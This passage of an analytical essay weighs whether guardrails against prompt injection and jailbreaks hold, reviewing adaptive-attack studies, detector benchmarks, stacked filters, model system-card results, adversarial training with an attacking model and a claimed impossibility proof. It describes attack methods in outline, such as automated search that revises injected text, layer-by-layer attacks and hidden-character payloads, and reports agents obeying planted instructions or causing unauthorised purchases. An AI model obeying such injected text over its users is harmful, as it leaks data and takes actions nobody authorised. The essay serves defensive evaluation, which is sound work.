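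*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise by watching the work instead of answering each approval request. This may be a better use of their attention, but they can't stop an action that finishes before they notice it.

Asking users fewer and better questions should help. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are asked to approve, so they evidently read plans more carefully than other requests, though they are usually judging a plan's quality and not its security. CaMeL produces a complete plan before it touches any data, so a person can usefully review the plan once. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that an email is fairly easy to review on a desktop computer but much harder to review through a voice interface, and that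 even a vigilant person can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

Auto mode did much better than the testers in the same study, so a guardrail inside a system of hard limits may be the best available replacement for a tired human. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

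## Do guardrails hold against attackers who adapt?

Guardrail makers and their critics disagree about how well a guardrail protects against an attacker who studies it and keeps revising the attack to get past it. Most published detection rates can't settle the disagreement because they come from static tests, which replay attacks that somebody collected before seeing the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker can change the attack in response to the defence.

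### Twelve defences and a persistent attacker

The best-known adaptive test is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Schulhoff co-wrote. The paper tested 12 published defences of four kinds. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Test cases in which an adaptive attack succeeded |
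|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Above 95 per cent |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 per cent or more |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71 per cent for PIGuard, 90 per cent or more for the rest |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95 per cent for MELON, every case for Data Sentinel |

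Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. In static tests, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1 per cent of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2 per cent.

The automated attacks all work in roughly the same way: a program proposes texts, scores the results, keeps the most promising texts and revises them. Against most of the injection defences, a language model revised the texts, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. It received the agent's response each time, along with the detector's confidence score when the target was a detector. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing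 power that would take.

They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know which defence they faced, if any. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This comparison overstates how well individuals did, since it treats a large crowd as one attacker. Only three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

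Most individual submissions failed, as in the LLMail-Inject contest. In the Prompt Guard challenge, between 1 and 24 per cent succeeded, depending on the model behind the detector.

### How much the detectors helped

The same search also attacked agents with no defence, which shows what each detector added. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Detector | Static attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median attempts to first success | Tasks completed |
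|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

In scenarios where the search succeeded, Prompt Guard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 21, which hardly matters to an automated attacker. PIGuard did much better, stopping the search in 29 per cent of scenarios and more than tripling the median in the rest. But with PIGuard running, the agent completed only about half as many tasks. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether detectors tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate would still provide such gains.

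These results show that guardrails protect much less than the static tests suggested, but they don't support Schulhoff's blunt claim that guardrails don't work. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a useful but limited component that can stop unsophisticated attackers.

The study has several limits. It followed each defence's own test procedure where it could, so figures for different defences are not always comparable. It tested the defences one at a time, so it has less evidence for its remark that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem than for its main results. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 Mini, one of the newer ones, resisted the search better than the others even with no added defence.

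The attacker also had large advantages in these tests. Someone who emails a company's assistant usually can't see its tool calls and may learn only whether the stolen file arrives, although they can practise on a public detector such as PIGuard. With Meta's Llama 3.3 as the model, the search still succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence's design, compared with 95 per cent when they did.

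Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because attacks on these designs were guaranteed to fail in most of the study's scenarios. This is good evidence for hard limits, even though they make systems less useful.

### A detector can fail before anyone adapts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used 1,445 prompts to test ten freely available models that detect harmful requests. About 1,300 came from public collections, and the other 145 were new. Many of the new ones presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work, such as research or a corporate security check.

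Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, labelled 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones. The other models also did worse on the new prompts, possibly because the public prompts, or others very like them, were in the training data. Young can't prove this, and the new prompts may have been a harder kind.

Some of the new prompts labeled "harmful" may be harmless. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), and a trainee could ask that in good faith. The new set is also small, but the margin of error, about 8 percentage points, is far too small to explain a fall of 57 points. Nobody adapted the prompts to a particular detector, so a determined attacker might get past one even more often.

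A small gap between the two sets doesn't necessarily mean that a guardrail works well. The smallest gap, 6.5 points, belonged to an IBM model that labelled only 56.2 per cent of the public prompts correctly. That model and one from NVIDIA also wrote a substantive answer instead of a verdict in 11 and 14 per cent of their responses respectively, and some of those answers contained the harmful content the models should have blocked. An operator can keep such answers from reaching users, but still has to decide what to do with a request that has no verdict.

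### The detectors of 2026

Some makers of newer detectors run adaptive tests themselves. *WARD* (2026) describes a detector for web agents that trains against an attacking program. The program finds texts that get past the detector, the detector learns from them, and the cycle repeats. This is a sensible approach. Nasr and colleagues say that only this kind of training has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

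*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that tries to work out whether the user's request or outside text caused a tool call. Its developers adapted the attack method of Nasr and colleagues and reported a low attack success rate after 200 attempts per scenario. They then allowed 500 attempts to check that they hadn't stopped too early. They acknowledge that the defence is weaker when the attacker's goal closely matches the user's task. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks in which a model grades each request on a scale such as 0 to 9, and the probabilities of the digits are used as a score. The paper reports strong robustness, including against adaptive attacks.

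These defences are the most promising against attackers who adapt, but their developers also tested them. Earlier defences did well in their developers' tests too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low success rates in static tests but rates of up to 50 per cent in adaptive ones. That figure may overstate the risk in an average scenario, because the adaptive tests used 40 scenarios chosen for their vulnerability and the paper proposes a rival defence.

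Outside testers have also beaten one of the strongest deployed systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, developed an automated attack that worked even though the attacker could see only whether the system blocked each input. An attacker therefore doesn't always need the confidence scores that Nasr and colleagues provided. But according to the summary of the research, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the attack triggers many flags during development, which gives the provider a chance to stop the attacker before the method is ready.

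Safeguards have also become harder to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the testers eventually broke every system.

Static tests may still approximate the attacks many of today's attackers use fairly well. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections from real websites and tried them on seven agents. Unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks. When an attacking program could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 31 to 95 per cent. The people who planted the original injections evidently hadn't adapted them to these agents. A company that faces only such attackers is fairly safe for now, but it can't know when a better one will arrive.

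Chen and colleagues also found that when a model had followed an injection during a task, it recognised the same injection as an attack 74 per cent of the time in a separate test. A separate model whose only task is detection can therefore catch attacks that the working agent misses. But false alarms remain a problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the general-purpose models they tried as detectors, flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of harmless pages. A small detector they trained for the purpose flagged between 1 and 7 per cent, depending on the page format.

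### Do stacked filters fail together?

If one filter misses a share *p*₁ of attacks and another misses *p*₂, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. People who multiply the two miss rates assume that ρ is zero.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether guardrails miss the same attacks, using 560 dangerous actions that an agent might propose. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their misses were independent, which gives a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. Pairing one of the judges with a set of 174 text patterns worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4 per cent, but the pair missed only 1.3 per cent, about what independence would predict.

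A pattern filter's score on its own was a poor guide to what it added to a panel of three judges. When Yang extended the filter's patterns to cover cloud services, its miss rate fell by a fifth, but it caught no more of the dangerous actions that the panel had missed. Yang did not test an adaptive attacker, who could write an action that matches none of the patterns. Even without one, the filter missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions in a collection from an unfamiliar field.

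Young's results also suggest that similar detectors make many of the same mistakes. At least seven of the ten models got the same 291 prompts wrong, about a fifth of the total. A company may gain little by buying a second detector of the same type.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards against adaptive attackers on Vicuna-7B, an older model that is easy to jailbreak. With no safeguard, 74 per cent of attacks succeeded. With a guard model, a large classifier that checks requests and answers, 3 per cent did. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference on their own.

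The full stack of seven guardrails let through 2 per cent of attacks, hardly better than the guard model alone. But it refused 83 per cent of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, compared with 26 per cent for the guard model. Without the guard model, the remaining six let through 57 per cent of attacks, compared with 65 per cent for the best of them alone. Based on separate tests of the six, the expected figure was 47 per cent. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone.

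The guard model's strength also depended on the type of attack. A different type got past it in 19 per cent of attempts, with a thirtieth of the search effort.

Stacking defences looks better in an experiment reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defences in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells testing. An automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a system prompt, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies. In 25 rounds it didn't get all three from any defended system. Given more time, it broke the input filter in round 39, the written security rules in round 49, and each of the other defences that relied on a model within 300 rounds. When the researchers combined these defences, the system lasted 500 rounds without revealing any secret word for word, though small fragments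 of other text leaked in 23 of 5,000 attempts.

An attacker who can work on one layer at a time may do far better. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a layered pipeline on a set of clearly harmful requests. Ordinary attacks never succeeded, but attacking the pipeline layer by layer worked 71 per cent of the time, and 33 per cent of the time when the attacker had no access to it. The attacker with access could tell which layer had blocked a request. An operator can at least withhold that information by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the request.

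Together, these studies support adding a layer that works differently from the existing ones and testing all the layers together before relying on them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly argues that a detector that scores 10 per cent better on a fixed benchmark is usually no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade, whereas a different type of signal gives the attacker another problem to solve.

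### How to read a vendor's detection rate

A sound test uses the finished system, with the guardrail set to the threshold the customer will use. The attackers know how the defence works and have time to improve their attacks, and at least some of them are human. They also attack the same system with the guardrail switched off, for comparison. The testers report in how many scenarios the attackers succeeded and after how many attempts, along with the false-positive rate on realistic harmless text.

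A test can be called adaptive without showing how a guardrail would perform against a serious attacker. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports two adaptive tests of a jailbreak detector. One adds standard injection phrases to known jailbreaks. The other replaces words with synonyms so that the prompts look less like stored examples, but this made them easier for the detector to catch. A serious attacker would have dropped that change, so the synonym test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against such an attacker.

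The measure of success also needs checking. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks against one defence, an output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. But their scoring looked for much the same thing: exact secrets or long word-for-word passages. If the model had encoded a secret, the filter could have let it through and the scoring would have recorded no leak. The perfect score was therefore nearly inevitable, though the filter is still worth having.

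A buyer whose vendor advertises a detection rate of 99 per cent could ask:

- Which attacks did you use, and were they or similar ones in the training data? One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked every prompt in one type of attack and none in another.
- What was the false-positive rate at the same threshold, and on what text?
- Who tried to beat the detector, what could they see, and how many attempts did they get?
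- How often did the same attackers succeed without the detector?
- What does it catch that our existing defences miss?

If the vendor can answer only the first two questions, the 99 per cent figure estimates what share of known attacks the product would stop. That protection can be worth paying for, especially if the company receives many crude attacks. But the figure does not justify letting an agent do something that would be unsafe if the detector failed.

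### What result would settle the question

The most useful result would be a graph from an independent test that shows the share of scenarios broken as the number of attempts grows, with and without the guardrail. If the guarded line levels off far below the other one, at a false-positive rate that users can tolerate, the makers are right to call the guardrail a measured layer of defense. If the two lines nearly coincide, the critics are right about that product. If the guarded line reaches the same level after more attempts, the guardrail delays attackers, which helps only if someone uses the delay to catch them or fix the weakness.

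The published evidence fits the last two descriptions best. Prompt Guard made little difference to the search by Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic's classifiers seem to delay attackers and produce warnings. PIGuard came closest to levelling off, but with a heavy loss of usefulness. The newer detectors could still change this conclusion if they hold up when outsiders test them as hard.

Hard limits also need testing against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attacking CaMeL and a similar system called Progent with attackers who know the policies. They would try to forge the labels that show where data came from and to persuade users to approve harmful actions. The testers would also record how many tasks the agent completes and how often it asks for approval. Confidence in these systems is justified if attacks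 almost never succeed, but if they fail as the earlier defences did, their good published results also came from weak tests.

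## Will better-trained models settle the matter?

Detectors and permission checks matter because models sometimes follow a stranger's instructions. If developers could train a model that almost never did, the email assistant would read the supplier's hidden command, ignore it and finish the summary. The dispute over guardrails would then matter much less. Optimists can point to the test results in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Those results improved quickly during 2026.

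### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trains models to resist prompt injections. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. In each exercise, GPT-Red plants an instruction in the part of the defender's input that it controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and earns a reward if the defender follows it. The defender earns a reward for resisting and completing its original task, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer.

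OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of an earlier public contest, where it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human contestants. In the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, people had done better than the automated search, so automated attackers seem to have improved a great deal. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

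GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. But OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, and the email assistant mostly faces indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a failure rate of 3.77 per cent for indirect injections, about 75 times the rate for direct ones.

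### Anthropic's results from February to July

Anthropic publishes more detailed figures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February, and the company retested several other models for the Opus 5 card in July. The result with safeguards for Opus 4.8, released in May, comes from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

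For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan. In computer use, the model looks at a screen and clicks, as a person would. The July browser tests used attacks by professional testers. All the figures below are for models using extended thinking, meaning they reason at length before acting.

| Model | Setting | What the figure counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
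|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Goals reached within 200 attempts | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Success on one attempt | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Goals reached within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Successful attempts, ten per scenario | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | Coding | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
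| Opus 5 | Browser | Scenarios broken within ten attempts | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

No attacks on Claude succeeded in the February coding tests, but attacks succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios in July. A stronger attacker is a more likely explanation than a worse model. The February card shows the same effect in computer use. The previous model had scored a perfect 0 per cent on the old version of that test, so Anthropic and Gray Swan made the attacker stronger. Against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the old attacker achieved 7.1 per cent of its goals within 200 attempts and the new one achieved 85.7 per cent, so a perfect score may mean only that the developer needs a harder test.

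The browser tests changed too. In February, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 without safeguards in 2.1 per cent of 389 scenarios. In July, they succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129, or 63 per cent.

The safest comparisons come from running the same test on two models. In July, Anthropic reported these results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without safeguards:

- **Coding:** broken scenarios fell from 23 to 13 out of 40.
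- **Computer use:** they fell from 7 to 1 out of 14.
- **Browser:** they fell from 81 to 11 out of 129.

That is a large improvement for about two months, and the optimists are right to take it seriously, but progress isn't steady. According to VentureBeat, 5.9 per cent of browser attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards. In the July card, the figure for its successor, Mythos 5, was 29.7 per cent. Both cards report 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, so the test probably didn't change between them.

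### Attempts, scenarios and safeguards

The 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 is a share of attempts. Since each scenario allowed ten attempts, the attackers broke twice as large a share of the scenarios. The gap between the two measures can be much wider when the successes cluster. In computer use, 0.54 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of them fell in one scenario, where about 7.5 per cent of attempts succeeded. The 0.54 per cent average describes neither that scenario nor the other 13, where no attempt succeeded, very well. With so few scenarios, the share of scenarios broken is also a very rough estimate. Breaking 1 of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

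Extended thinking reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 17.4 to 7.0 per cent in coding but raised them from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent in the browser. A company that turns it on to get better answers may change its assistant's resistance to attack without knowing it.

These tests used two safeguards. Probes inspect the text that tools return and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that can block the model's actions. With the probes alone, attackers broke Opus 5 in 4 coding scenarios instead of 13. The probes did much less for Opus 4.8 in computer use, where the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.1 to 5.1 per cent but the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8. With 200 attempts, an attacker could still break a scenario even if fewer attempts succeeded.

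The browser tests found no broken scenarios with auto mode on. Anthropic compared the bare model with its strongest protection and left out the setup in between, which runs the probes without auto mode. Claude Cowork, the agent product it tested, always runs the probes, so a customer who leaves auto mode off can't tell from these results whether their risk is closer to 11 broken scenarios or to none.

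Both parts of auto mode are guardrails, so the year's most impressive figure is poor evidence that training will make guardrails unnecessary. It is much better evidence for the makers' view that guardrails are a useful layer on top of a resistant model.

Stronger safeguards also have to avoid blocking legitimate work. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards in February, the false-positive rate in real use fell to a fifteenth of its earlier level. Attackers broke Opus 4.6, without extended thinking, in 3 of 389 scenarios under the new safeguards, compared with 1 under the old ones. Most customers would probably accept that trade-off, and the two-scenario difference could be chance.

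### Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks

Outside benchmarks make it easier to compare developers. Gray Swan built its indirect injection benchmark with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. In each of its 28 scenarios, an attacker plants an instruction to make an agent do something irreversible, such as destroy data or move money. The attacks come from a public competition, and the version in the Opus 5 card uses 1,130 that had tended to work on several models. The score is the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios.

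Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 16.5 per cent against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1 per cent would give about 38 per cent after 15. The actual figure is about half that, presumably because the successful attacks cluster in a few weak scenarios.

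This test replayed attacks from the competition, which took place before Opus 5 existed. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable because contestants did attack that model. By the same reasoning, the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 would probably have been higher if contestants had attacked it directly. Anthropic ran Claude without added safeguards, while the other developers' public services may have included some, so that difference doesn't appear to favour Claude.

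Setting the benchmark beside the developers' own indirect injection tests produces some awkward results.

| Model | Gray Swan set, success within 15 attempts | Developer's own test, successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.9% |

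The last column uses Anthropic's browser test without safeguards for the Claude models and OpenAI's own tests for the others, so only models from the same developer can be compared. OpenAI's three models rank in reverse order on the two tests, and Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the three Claude models on one and the strongest on the other. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark, yet almost a third of the browser attacks succeeded against the model without safeguards. Because results on one test may not carry over to another, a buyer choosing a model for an email assistant needs a test that includes emails.

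OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a larger version of the Gray Swan set, with 1,810 attacks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0 per cent. Sol scored 20.0 per cent on the smaller set, so Astra's 8.5 per cent can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent on that set. The drop from Sol to Astra is still encouraging, because OpenAI had continued its training against automated attackers and the benefit carried over to attacks people had written for a contest.

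### What zero successes in 129 can show

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from the result with auto mode. Statistics limits what that result can support. If an attacker's true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 129 tests it gives 2.3 per cent. If the true rate were any higher than that, the testers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success.

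Scenarios are a safer unit than attempts for calculating the bound, because attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios. If attempts were independent, those successes would have been spread over about 40. The 2.3 per cent bound therefore refers to an attacker who gets ten attempts at one scenario. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would give a tighter bound of about 0.23 per cent, but would require treating them as independent.

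The bound also holds only if a company's own situation resembles the ones in the test. Anthropic selected its 129 environments so that the model always saw the attack, which makes them harsher than ordinary browsing. But the card describes the attacks as already present in the environments and doesn't make clear whether anyone rewrote those attacks to beat auto mode. Rewriting can make an enormous difference, as it did in the tests of stand-alone detectors. In live bug bounties, people attack the newest model directly. Anthropic had reported such bounties for earlier models but was still setting one up for Opus 5.

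### Six thousand emails

The best-known public test of a single assistant is Fernando Irarrázaval's challenge, in which nobody got his email assistant to reveal a secret. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that the assistant ran on Opus 4.6 and that the roughly 6,000 attempts cost about $500 in model time. Google suspended the assistant's account because it was receiving so many emails.

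By the rule of three, the success rate of such emails would be below 0.05 per cent. But the 6,000 attempts came from 2,000 people, an average of three each. Teams that beat the text classifier in the LLMail-Inject contest needed 89 submissions on average, so most of Irarrázaval's challengers probably stopped long before they had learned much about the target. Willison's warning about more sophisticated attackers therefore still applies.

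Four months earlier, an automated attacker had achieved 78.6 per cent of its goals against the same model in computer use. Anthropic expects real-world success rates to be lower because the attacker had 200 attempts at each goal, had been optimised against Claude, and was tested in simplified scenarios where the model could always find the planted text. The challenge tested email, so it offers some reassurance to the owner of an email assistant, but little about the same model using websites.

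### The autumn models

The newest models continue the improvement in most respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card for those two models, also notes better resistance to indirect injection. On OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failure rate was about an eighteenth of Sol's.

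Resistance to injection doesn't guarantee resistance to misuse. In agent tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had declined in the GPT-6.2 models it released in November, and changed which high-risk requests they refuse. A company that moves its assistant to a new model should repeat its own tests, even if the new model is better overall.

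A model can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra office tasks made difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. Under the default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, 3.0 per cent of runs ended in an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, compared with 8.0 per cent for Sol. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause trouble, so the rates should be lower in ordinary work. Training against injections may do nothing to prevent such accidents, but a mail server that blocks outside addresses would stop an accidental leak as well as a malicious one.

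### Solved, or much harder?

The Decoder also reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI has since reported its largest improvements, but they don't contradict the admission. In the post about GPT-Red, OpenAI writes that scaling up the training keeps revealing new kinds of attack that work on existing models. One such kind succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but some attacks of this known type still get through.

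In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier similarly considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases. One of his readers objected that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That may be true, but it doesn't show that better training would settle the matter, because the models in these cards still learn the distinction from examples.

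The optimists' best argument is that developers can now produce attacks faster than criminals can. A developer has far more computing power than most attackers, keeps its best attacking model private and can use each new model to build a stronger one. If this continues, the remaining attacks may become so rare and hard to find that few people bother looking for them. Anthropic adds that a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt.

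The main difficulty is that attackers still move second. They can study a deployed model until the developer replaces it, and whatever they find may work on everyone who uses it. Anthropic points out that a single text planted on a public page can reach any agent that reads it. Suppose 10,000 agents read such a page and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of obeying, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test. On average, about 20 would carry out the instruction. The real number could be close to zero or 10,000, because agents running the same model will often react to the same text in the same way.

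Whether 20 in 10,000 is acceptable depends on what the agents can do. If an assistant only summarises public web pages, a modern model may already be resistant enough that an extra detector isn't worth adding. If it can send contracts or pay invoices, one successful attack could do more harm than years of convenience would justify. Trained resistance is itself a guardrail that makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. Even if the optimists are entirely right, the company will still have to decide how much damage to allow on the rare occasion when the model obeys the wrong person.

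## Could any guardrail be complete in principle?

No defence so far has stopped every attack, but that doesn't prove a complete defence is impossible. Several researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically. If complete guardrails are proved impossible, a buyer can reject any promise of one without testing the product. The buyer may still learn very little from such a proof about how well an incomplete guardrail works.

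### The proof NIST announced in June 2026

NIST announced a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies similar reasoning to prompts.

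In his terms, a policy determines which prompts an AI system must block. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. He counts almost every safeguard as a checker, including classifiers, access controls and approval workflows. His main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement, connected with the forbidden prompts, that the checker can't verify no matter what proof it is given.

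The theorem assumes prompts of any length, unlimited computing power and infinitely many forbidden prompts. The last assumption is easy to accept, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt usually makes a longer forbidden prompt. The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt.
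2. This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.
3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This program has a fixed length apart from the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to store. An *n* of one million needs only 20 bits, so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
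5. If the program ever output an *x*, the statement about that *x* would be false, and the checker would have accepted a proof of a falsehood. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can't verify any of these true statements.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem extends the claim to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. NIST therefore advises AI developers to give up "one and done" security. They should employ red teams to look for new attacks, continuously update their guardrails against what the teams find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

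### A gap in the argument

The conclusion about evasion doesn't follow from the proof as Vassilev set it out in 2025. The checker can't verify the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a guardrail doesn't need that length. It has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden, and the argument doesn't show that this is hard. The search in step 3 even requires a way to pick out the forbidden prompts, and a program that could do that could block them.

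The version for real systems has further problems. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would make a perfect filter. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every prompt that fits into a modern model, and this matters, but the obstacle is practical rather than logical. Also, in one of the two cases his proof considers, the "truth" that the checker can't verify is false, so we would expect the checker to reject it.

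Published criticism of this proof is hard to find, but its broadest reading is wrong. No prompt can change a mail server's rule against outside addresses, which is a counterexample to Vassilev's statement to NIST that some prompt can always "potentially evade and defeat any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system.

NIST's advice is still good. The tests in which adaptive attackers broke most published defences support it much better than the theorem does, because the theorem doesn't show how hard the next attack is to find or whether an update will help.

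### When a perfect guardrail exists

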